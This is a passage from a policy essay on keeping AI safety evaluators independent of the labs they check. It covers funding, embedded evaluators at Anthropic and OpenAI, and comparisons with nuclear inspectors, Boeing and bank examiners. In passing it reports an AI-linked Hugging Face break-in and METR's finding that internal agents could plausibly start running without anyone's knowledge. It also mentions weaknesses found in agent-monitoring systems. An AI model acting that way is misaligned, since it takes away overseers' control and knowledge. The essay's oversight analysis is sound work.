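AI companies also pay for some outside work directly. Anthropic is paying for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards. According to CNBC, Anthropic wrote on its blog that the work was too urgent to wait for a settled funding system, but that in the long term the money should come "from pooled or government sources". Some evaluators raise money from investors instead. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for AI models, announced a $40 million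 funding round in August 2026.

METR depends on donations and is now rich by the standards of the field. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its contributions in all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. This comparison may exaggerate METR's growth, because donors can spread a commitment over several years. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a program that pools wealthy donors' gifts. That exceeded METR's total contributions for the year, so much of it presumably arrived later. Even so, METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and $71 million could pay 50 people $500,000 each for almost three years.

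METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. It has a small contract with the European AI Office, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. AI companies give it free use of their models, and METR promises to disclose in its reports on a company any conflict of interest it cannot remove. A nonprofit can refuse a company's payments more easily than it can avoid gifts from the company's shareholders, since its donors may hold AI shares.

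The fourth source could soon be much larger than the others. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. As an illustration, if they together own 10 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, the pledge would be worth $80 billion, more than a thousand times METR's $71 million. Only part of it would go to AI safety, but even a small part would transform the field.

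The value of such gifts is also volatile. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen towards $1 trillion by 28 November (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). A nonprofit counting on a fixed number of shares would have lost up to about two-fifths of its expected income in nine days.

### Does Anthropic's money keep critics quiet?

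The day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing towards AI that improves itself and of weakening its safety commitments. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, reportedly said that other safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed.

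The Center for AI Safety makes a broader version of this claim in its newsletter. *AISN #86* describes Anthropic's leadership as "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety organizations and argues that organizations and researchers avoid criticizing Anthropic for fear of losing future grants or jobs.

"Sole funder" is hard to defend as a description of late 2026. Moskovitz's fortune comes mostly from Facebook, governments contribute, and the center itself has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The center may be counting personal ties as well as money. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The claim is more plausible as a forecast, because a group might well keep quiet in 2026 hoping for a large gift in 2027.

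More than 1,000 people signed the statement. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and a co-founder of Hugging Face among them. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that another signatory, who uses the name Beff Jezos, campaigns for faster AI development. None of these people needs an AI safety grant. One would expect this pattern if grants kept safety groups quiet, but also if most safety groups disagreed with the statement. The center's own newsletter gives a similar explanation, that many people in the field assume Anthropic is the most responsible developer.

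Anthropic does not appear to have directly answered the claim about funding. A spokesperson defended the company in general terms, telling Nolan that it had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

Some people in the field have still criticized Anthropic in public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), METR published an estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up, and the estimate supported a former employee's warnings. When Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating, Dario Amodei gave a long, substantive reply, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes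 in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

These cases show that Anthropic's critics can speak and keep working, but not how many others stayed silent. A group protecting its funding would be unlikely to admit it. Hendrycks was in a good position to hear private opinions because his organization was collecting signatures, but he also wanted the statement to look widely supported, and he has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. It would be better to compare signing rates between groups that expect money from Anthropic's shareholders and similar groups that do not, but nobody appears to have done this.

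### When the employer is also the funder

One project could become the main source of the field's funding without making any grants itself, because the donors' wealth would come from its shares. If one company pulled far ahead, its shares would rise while its rivals' fell, and donors with AI wealth would increasingly hold it in that company. If the leading companies merged by exchanging shares, their founders and early staff would all own part of the same project. These donors could favor the project without instructions from its managers. A donor might hesitate to pay for research that could delay a release and lower the value of her shares, or she might simply trust old friends who work there.

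Shareholders can sell once a company is public. A donor who moved the proceeds into an ordinary mix of investments would no longer lose much if the project did badly, so she could fund criticism of it with little financial risk, though she might still admire it.

A government project could reach the same position through the national budget, because the state that employed the safety researchers would also pay for the universities and institutes where they might otherwise work. Sakharov faced this in the Soviet Union, though a democratic government would meet more resistance from its courts and legislature.

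In the running example, a researcher with no rival employer had an alternative worth 10 points, which gave her a share of 45 under Nash's rule. Suppose a grant that includes computing time makes her best alternative worth 30 and raises her share to 55. If she thinks she has an even chance of losing the grant after a dispute with the project, leaving is worth only 20 on average, and her share is 50. If the project itself controls the grant and would certainly cancel it, her share returns to 45.

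### What a grant cannot buy

Money is most useful to a researcher who can also get computing power, model access and legal protection. Suppose she spends her entire $1.5 million on computing, at $2 an hour for each advanced chip. That buys 750,000 chip-hours, enough to run 100 chips for about ten months, which is plenty for many experiments on small models. A cluster of 100,000 chips, such as a company might use for training, would use the same number of chip-hours in seven and a half hours.

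A researcher whose funding moves with her still cannot buy access to unreleased models if their developer refuses. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. An evaluator without that access could not have done this research, however well funded. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without anyone's knowledge, at least on a small scale, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

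Even testing a public model can create legal trouble. Companies' terms of use often forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards, and a company can suspend the account of anyone who tries. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Later that year, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt such researchers from a law against bypassing digital locks. A former employee needs legal protection more than other researchers do, because the project could accuse her of using its trade secrets to decide what to test.

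The following invented values illustrate how these things might add up, with the project's fallback still at 20 points:

| What she would have outside | Value of her best alternative | Her share by Nash's rule | What she loses if dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| A portable grant | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| The grant and computing power | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| The grant, computing power, model access and legal protection | 50 | 65 | 15 |

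Stopping the training run takes 50 points, so with the grant alone she could get it stopped only by giving up everything else, including her salary. With everything in the last row, she would have 15 points left after getting it stopped. But if the project can withdraw her access when she leaves, her best alternative is worth 30 points, regardless of any promises made to her. The grant would still let her study public models, train students or advise a regulator, and some researchers would value that work more highly than the table's scores imply.

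### Ways to set up a fund

An endowment can become independent of the company that funded it, as HHMI did. In 1953 the businessman Howard Hughes gave the new institute all the shares of Hughes Aircraft, a defence contractor, and made himself its only trustee. After his death a court appointed independent trustees, who sold the company to General Motors in 1985 for about $5 billion. An AI safety endowment would need to be quicker to sell its shares in the company that funded it. To give 90 researchers $1 million a year each while spending 5 percent of its assets each year, it would need $1.8 billion, or a little over 2 percent of the illustrative $80 billion pledge.

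Once the endowment had sold its shares, the project could not stop the payments. The endowment's trustees still could, so the founders should not be able to appoint or remove them. A researcher would also need a written award for a fixed term, as with a guaranteed post.

A compulsory levy would not depend on the company's generosity. British gambling companies used to pay voluntarily for research on gambling harm, and critics questioned whether that research was independent. Since April 2025 the companies have had to pay a levy of between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they win from customers, and a fifth of the money goes to research through a public agency. A 0.1 percent levy on an AGI project with annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. The project would also be paying for research without choosing who does it. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has helped draft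 American legislation on licensed evaluators, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

The legislature could cut researchers off by repealing the levy, and ministers could do so by appointing a compliant board. Both steps would be more tempting if the state owned the project. With a levy on revenue, researchers who persuaded the project to delay a product would reduce their own funding. A fixed annual charge would avoid this.

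With several funders, no single board could end a researcher's career. If three funders each had an even chance of dropping her after a dispute, and they decided independently, her chance of losing all three would be one in eight. Her grant with computing power would then be worth 27.5 points on average when she left, instead of 20 with a single funder. But three foundations whose donors own the same shares may all drop her for the same reason, and funders in a small field often ask one another about applicants. Separate boards mean more paperwork for everyone, and they help most when the money comes from different places, such as a software fortune, a European government and a levy.

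Only a grant with access rights would address the problem in the last row of the table. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model. A researcher studying the dangers of a very large online platform can apply to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests and can keep data secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must give her the data. A fund could pair its grants with a similar right to examine an AGI project's models. Lawmakers are already considering oversight inside AI companies. California's proposals of November 2026 include independent monitors at the laboratories (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

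The regulator could still cut the researcher off by withdrawing its approval, and a government could by denying her a security clearance. The project would also keep some power to object. Under the European law, a platform has 15 days to object that a request would endanger its security or trade secrets, though it must then suggest another way to provide the data. Almost any useful request to an AGI project would involve its trade secrets, so the researcher's access would depend largely on who judged the objections and whether she could keep working under supervision until a decision was made.

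## Employment contracts held by government or another outside body

A safety researcher could work inside the project, on the same systems as its own staff, while a government agency or another outside body held her employment contract. The project's managers could dispute her findings, but they could not cut her pay or dismiss her. A researcher with a portable grant, by contrast, would work outside the project.

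Inspectors and visiting scientists in other fields have worked under contracts held by outside bodies for decades, and in 2026 AI companies began admitting outside evaluators on similar terms. How well this arrangement protects a researcher depends on how much power the project still has over her.

### Six powers over a researcher

An ordinary employer hires a researcher, pays her, assigns her work, controls her access to its systems and can dismiss her. It may also decide her next job, through a promotion or a reference. Moving her contract to an outside body takes hiring, pay and dismissal away from the AGI project, but the project usually keeps control of access. If it is the only organization building AGI, it also offers the next job she is most likely to want.

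The table shows who holds each power in several existing arrangements and under four possible employers of record. Boeing's representatives are company employees who certify parts of its aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. The New York Fed is the branch of the US central bank that supervises many of the largest American banks.

| Position | Hires | Pays | Assigns work | Grants access | Can dismiss | Likely next employer |
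|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project employee | Project | Project | Project | Project | Project | Project |
| Nuclear inspector | Regulator | Regulator, mostly from plants' fees | Regulator | Federal law | Regulator | Regulator or a power company |
| Boeing representative | Boeing, with the regulator's approval | Boeing | Boeing, under the regulator's rules | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing |
| New York Fed examiner | New York Fed | New York Fed | New York Fed | Federal law | New York Fed | New York Fed or a bank |
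| Visiting scientist at CERN | Home institution | Home institution | Home institution and the experiment | CERN | Home institution | Another university |
| METR evaluator at Anthropic | METR | METR, from donations | METR | Anthropic | METR | METR or an AI company |
| Faculty evaluator at Anthropic | Faculty | Faculty, with Anthropic's money | Faculty, on terms agreed with Anthropic | Anthropic | Faculty | Faculty or an AI company |
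| Apollo evaluator at OpenAI | Apollo | Apollo | Apollo, within an agreed scope | OpenAI | Apollo | Apollo or an AI company |
| Employee of a legislature's agency | Agency | Agency, from a budget the legislature sets | Agency | Law | Agency | Agency or the project |
| Employee of a foreign institute | Institute | Foreign government | Institute | Project | Institute | Institute or the project |
| Employee of an international body | Body | Member states | Body | Treaty | Body | Body or the project |
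| Employee of an independent trust | Trust | Endowment | Trust | Project, unless a law requires it | Trust | Trust or the project |

An outside contract removes one reason for researchers to tell managers what they want to hear. In Prendergast's model of "yes men", the worker slants her report toward what she thinks the manager believes, because the manager also decides her pay. If somebody else decided her pay, she would gain less by doing this, though she might start slanting her reports toward her new employer's opinion.

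An outside employer could also have some of the power of a union. In the earlier example, ten researchers got 15 points in total by negotiating separately and 45 by negotiating together. A body that employed all ten could threaten to withdraw them all at the same time. But a body set up to watch the project would hesitate to leave it unwatched, so managers might not believe the threat unless the law required the training run to stop whenever the researchers were absent.

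### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They work there every day, usually at least two to a site. Federal rules require the operator to give them an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The operator's staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors must not own shares in the companies they inspect.

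The commission has long had a policy of moving inspectors to another site after at most seven years, so that they do not become too friendly with the people they watch. The drawback is that a new inspector has to learn an unfamiliar plant. The policy works because there are dozens of plants. If there were only one AGI project, its inspectors would have no similar site to move to. Their employer could move them between teams within the project, or bring them back to headquarters every few years to study public models, but at headquarters their knowledge of the newest systems would go out of date.

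People employed by an outside body may still make decisions that favor the company they oversee. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the plant while the damage grew. The previous autumn, the commission's staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of December, but they agreed to let it run until mid-February. The commission's inspector general later found that they had done so largely to spare the owner expense.

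### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these people itself and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing chose its own representatives, and they reported to Boeing managers. They were still supposed to make their judgements for the FAA, but Boeing kept every power listed in the table.

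Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The report also describes cases in which representatives knew about safety concerns and did not report them to the FAA. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the crashes, and people who felt pressure may have been more likely to answer it.

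In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve new representatives and made it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with their work. The following year, the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 representatives, and about a third of those interviewed still described pressure or difficulty being open with the regulator. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress concluded that Boeing's reorganization had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough.

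A single AGI project might offer a similar compromise, in which its employees took an oath to an outside regulator and had a legal right to stop a training run. The sign-off rules discussed earlier would then depend on people whose pay the project set. Boeing's experience suggests that an outside body needs to set these employees' pay and decide whether they keep their jobs, as well as approve their appointment.

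### Bank examiners

The New York Fed's examiners had an independent employer and a legal right to see almost anything in a bank. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. In *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, Beim and his colleague Christopher McCurdy found that examiners deferred too much to the banks. One person they interviewed said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Examiners were also afraid to contradict their own superiors. Managers wanted consensus, and reaching it took so long that strong criticisms came out weak.

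The New York Fed hired new specialists partly to correct this, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who started in October 2011 and worked on the supervision of Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change her finding. She refused, and in May 2012 the New York Fed dismissed her, citing her performance. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In the recordings, which ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* reported on in 2014, officials discussed how gently to approach the bank.

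Segarra sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2014. The law she relied on protected reports of violations of a law or regulation, and the judge ruled that the Fed guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was neither. The recordings don't show whether she lost her job because she was a poor examiner or because she was inconvenient. But Goldman did not need power over her contract for her to lose her job, since her own employer disliked the conflict.

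A safety researcher with an outside employer could face the same problem, because that employer would want to keep its access, avoid a public quarrel and stay on good terms with people its staff met every week. She would need protection from both her employer and the project, including a right to take a disagreement to a legislature or another regulator. Her contract could also let her attach a signed dissent to any report, so that her superiors could overrule her finding but not hide it.

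### CERN

CERN employs a few thousand people, mostly to run its accelerators and buildings. More than 12,000 visiting scientists use these facilities, and most of them work for universities and national laboratories around the world. In the largest experiments, a board of representatives from the participating institutions chooses the leaders. If a physicist at the University of Bologna criticizes CERN's management, it cannot cut her salary, because the university pays it.

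Altman compared a merger of the leading AI laboratories to CERN, but a merger would normally put all their researchers on one payroll. If the project also copied CERN's employment arrangements, most researchers would have separate employers, and one who fell out with the project could return to her university. Plans for an AGI consortium rarely mention this advantage of the CERN model.

CERN's experiments publish their results, so a physicist's university can judge her work and other universities can decide whether to hire her. This would be harder with an AGI project, which would keep much of its work secret. Home institutions also cannot guarantee access. In November 2024 CERN ended its cooperation with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, and several hundred scientists from Russian institutes could no longer take part in its experiments, although their institutes still employed them. Some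 avoided the ban by moving to institutes in other countries. AGI researchers could do the same only if many employers were entitled to send people to the project.

### Embedded evaluators at AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's, but is employed by an outside organization. The usual argument for embedding evaluators is that tests on a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's controls and procedures as on the model.

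Anthropic's agreement with METR is the strongest so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted material. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six work separately from their METR colleagues, which limits leaks but leaves them with fewer people to consult.

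Anthropic changed its position only after some bargaining. On 5 October, it and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions. By 8 October, its talks with some evaluators had changed. It still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

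Faculty, which Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, has a weaker position. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, and it has run a joint business group with Faculty's owner, Accenture, since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory while doing other significant business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

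Anthropic's money is probably less of a threat to Accenture's independence than it first appears. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But a manager at Faculty would be running a much smaller business with one very large customer, and the people who write the reports work for that manager.

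In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their access covers only the models, periods and safety claims that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it looks bad. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI selects them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

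| Term | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, though METR gets free use of models | Anthropic pays | Apollo's usual policy is to charge market rates |
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk staff | More limited than METR's | Agreed models, periods and safety claims |
| Redaction | Narrow, and METR can challenge it publicly | No settled standard | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
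| Publication | METR needs no approval | More limited than METR's | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Ending the arrangement | No law makes Anthropic continue | No law makes Anthropic continue | The pilot ends after four months |

An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also makes a worried employee's account hard to use, especially after the October dismissals. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with their staff, which would help both the evaluators and the employees they interview.

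METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly write for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The next job in the table can therefore apply to a whole organization, since an evaluator's owners may hope to sell it to the company it evaluates.

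Outside researchers have already produced useful findings during short stays at AI companies. In March 2026 one METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. In October METR published similar results after one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks at OpenAI. METR has also contradicted a company that gave it access. It wrote in November that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that review was separate from the embedded program.

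These agreements depend on an evaluator's relationship with the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need to keep good relations with the companies influenced how hard METR contested their redactions. METR would presumably concede more often to a single AGI project that controlled all its access to frontier models.

Evaluators and companies have discussed a measure that would create some of this dependence earlier, while several laboratories still offer frontier access. To prevent leaks, an evaluator working inside one laboratory might not be allowed to work at another at the same time. Companies have a real interest in this, because someone who moves between rival laboratories could carry secrets without meaning to. If the restriction applied to a whole evaluation organization rather than to each employee, the organization would have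 only one source of frontier access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a more basic concern, that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. An embedded evaluator can usually publish, eventually, a finding that a training run was dangerous, but none of the 2026 agreements described here lets her stop the run.

### Monitors and auditors from outside

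The independent monitors in California's November proposals would resemble nuclear inspectors if the state employed them and the law gave them access, but they would resemble Faculty if each developer chose and paid its own monitor. The monitors might have to leave if the federal government took over a laboratory they were watching, because the US Constitution generally bars states from regulating federal operations without permission from Congress.

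Leading AI companies made a weaker promise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump in September 2026. They agreed to set up internal teams to track what their models can do, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. The committee will also judge whether the companies are complying. In December the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported that the companies had promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and that the White House said the companies wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

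The accord is voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors, so the auditors will find it hard to criticize them, as auditors usually do with customers. Without any new law, the committee could select the auditors and require its approval before a company ends their contracts. A company could then no longer replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one on its own. The committee's members would also need fixed terms, or the companies could replace them instead.

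### When the government owns the project

Suppose the US Department of Energy ran the only AGI project, and the safety researchers inside it worked for the Department of Commerce. They would have different managers and a different department on their contracts, but the president could give orders to the heads of both departments, so a critic of this remedy could reasonably say that the researchers still had the same employer.

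The separation would still help in ordinary disputes. A project manager annoyed about a delayed test would have to persuade another department to dismiss the researcher, and most such quarrels would never become important enough to take to the White House. But a decision to stop a valuable training run would be important enough, so the contract would protect her least in the most important disputes.

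Civil-service law is supposed to protect federal employees from that kind of pressure. Once a career employee has completed a probationary period of a year or two, an agency can normally dismiss her only for cause, and must first give her written notice and a chance to reply. She can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In most American states, by contrast, private employers can dismiss employees for any reason the law does not forbid.

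These protections have weakened. In January 2025 President Trump revived a plan from his first term to remove them from career staff who influence policy by moving their positions into a new category, now called Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management issued its final rule in February 2026 and expected the category to cover about 50,000 positions, or 2 percent of the federal workforce. Agencies can dismiss people in those positions without the usual procedures, and those people cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The president decides by executive order which positions to move. Unions and other groups have challenged the plan in court.

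A scientist who only ran tests might stay outside the category. One who advised on whether a federal training run should continue would be easier to describe as influencing policy, and she is the person it is most important for this remedy to protect. Moving her into the category would also end her coverage under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which excludes positions that the president has exempted from the ordinary service because of their policy-making character. Under the rule, agencies must instead set up their own protections, so the agency would be judging complaints against itself.

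The Constitution gives government-employed safety researchers little protection when they report that a model is dangerous. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, and making such reports is part of a safety researcher's job.

Even officials who are meant to be independent can lose their jobs quickly. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal agencies from within, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors are the best model for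 this remedy.

A contract with another federal department would give a researcher in a federally owned project some protection, but she would need an employer outside the president's control to be safe in a serious dispute.

### Four employers outside the executive

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's largest agency, could hire safety researchers and send them to an AGI project as inspectors. The agency audits federal programs. Its head serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. It also has its own personnel system, so the president could not move its staff into Schedule Policy/Career.

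An agency of Congress could not give safety researchers every power they might need. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the head of the Government Accountability Office could not make binding decisions about budget cuts, because an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. A right to veto training runs would probably fail for the same reason. The researchers could inspect and report, and it would be up to Congress to act on their findings.

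Congress can also defund its own experts. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science, by ending the office's funding. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the Government Accountability Office's budget by about half, but Congress kept it roughly level. If one party controlled Congress and the presidency, the agency's legal independence might offer less protection than it seemed to.

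The president could not fire researchers employed by a foreign institute. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could send staff to an American project and keep paying them even if Washington disliked their reports. But it would not control their access to the project. The British scientists who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, including Rotblat, belonged to a British mission. Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and the last of the mission's scientists left the laboratory the following year. A foreign government might also withdraw a troublesome researcher in exchange for something it wanted more, such as access to the project's models.

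A treaty could give an international body a right of access to an AGI project. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs its own inspectors and sends them into nuclear facilities, but a government can object to particular people. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. The treaty could require reasons for each objection and let inspectors stay until a tribunal had considered it.

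Large member states can put pressure on the body itself. In 2002 the United States called a special meeting to remove José Bustani, the head of the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstaining. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to his post. International organizations are generally immune from national courts, so their staff depend on such tribunals. If the same consortium ran the AGI project and employed its inspectors, the arrangement would also have the problem of the two federal departments, except that a council of governments would control both sides instead of a president.

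An independent trust would be hardest to influence through pay. With an endowment like the one described earlier, it could employ researchers without asking a legislature or a company for money. Its deed could give them fixed terms and let an outside arbitrator decide whether a dismissal had good cause. However, the trust would have no right to enter the project. If it got one, people would reasonably ask who had chosen the trustees, because it would be strange in a democracy for a body that answered to nobody to be able to hold up the most valuable computation in the world.

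The best employer for safety researchers depends on who owns the AGI project. If a private company owned it, a trust with a legal right of access could employ them without relying on the company's money or exposing them to government pressure. If the federal government owned it, an agency of Congress would have the strongest claim to access and would be difficult for the president to punish. If a consortium owned it, a separate treaty body would be suitable, provided that the consortium's directors could not hire or fire its staff. In each case, the researchers would still need a law or treaty to give them access.

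### Hoping for a job at the project

Outside staff may be lenient with the project because they hope to work there one day. Studies of other regulators show that this can happen, but also that ambition can make people stricter.

DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator who worked on 284 lawsuits over misleading accounts. Those who later left for law firms that defend such cases were generally tougher than the others, although lawyers courting those firms might be expected to be lenient. Suing a company successfully showed law firms that a lawyer knew how to win. There was some evidence of leniency among lawyers in the regulator's Washington office.

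*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and also to other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring. Later patents cited the resulting patents less, which suggests they were of lower quality.

Finding a hidden flaw in a frontier model publicly demonstrates an AI evaluator's skill, much as winning a lawsuit does for a securities lawyer, and a project might want to hire her for it. But the securities lawyers mostly went to law firms, not to the companies they had sued. If there were only one AGI project, an evaluator who wanted to work on AGI would be applying to the organization she had criticized, with no competitor looking to hire someone who had embarrassed it. Her position would be closer to the patent examiner's.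 The project's managers might also value her technical skill but dislike strong public criticism, which would give her a reason to investigate thoroughly but tone down her public reports.

Some evaluators still criticize a company after joining it. Balesni and Wang both worked for outside evaluators before joining OpenAI, and both later accused it of punishing people who raised concerns.

A rule could bar the project from hiring the outside body's evaluators for some years after they leave. US law already bars senior bank examiners from taking jobs for one year at banks they recently supervised. California voids most agreements not to work for a particular employer, so a private body there would find it hard to put a similar ban in its own contracts, and a statute would have to impose it. Without that statute, an agreement between the body and the project not to hire each other's staff would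 closely resemble the no-poach agreements that lowered pay in Silicon Valley.

The ban would make the work less attractive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator has a one-in-three chance of later getting a job at the project that pays $150,000 a year more for four years. That chance is worth $200,000 to her. If she serves a four-year tour, her employer would have to add $50,000 a year to her salary to compensate her for losing that chance, which comes to $3 million a year for 60 evaluators. A one-year ban with full pay might cost more. If 15 of the 60 left each year on salaries of $300,000, their employer would pay $4.5 million a year to people who no longer worked for it.

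Either sum is small for a project with a budget in the billions. The larger drawback of a long ban is its effect on who would apply, because some of the best candidates want to build safe AI as well as inspect it and would have to choose. A ban would also make evaluators more dependent on the outside body. If the project could not hire them and nobody else was building AGI, that body would be the only employer that needed their most specialized skills. An examiner like Segarra would then have even more to lose by disagreeing with her superiors.

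A short ban with pay seems the better compromise. The employer could add the federal ethics rule that officials must step aside from matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating a job. It could also give evaluators permanent posts to return to between tours, so that fewer would need a job at the project.
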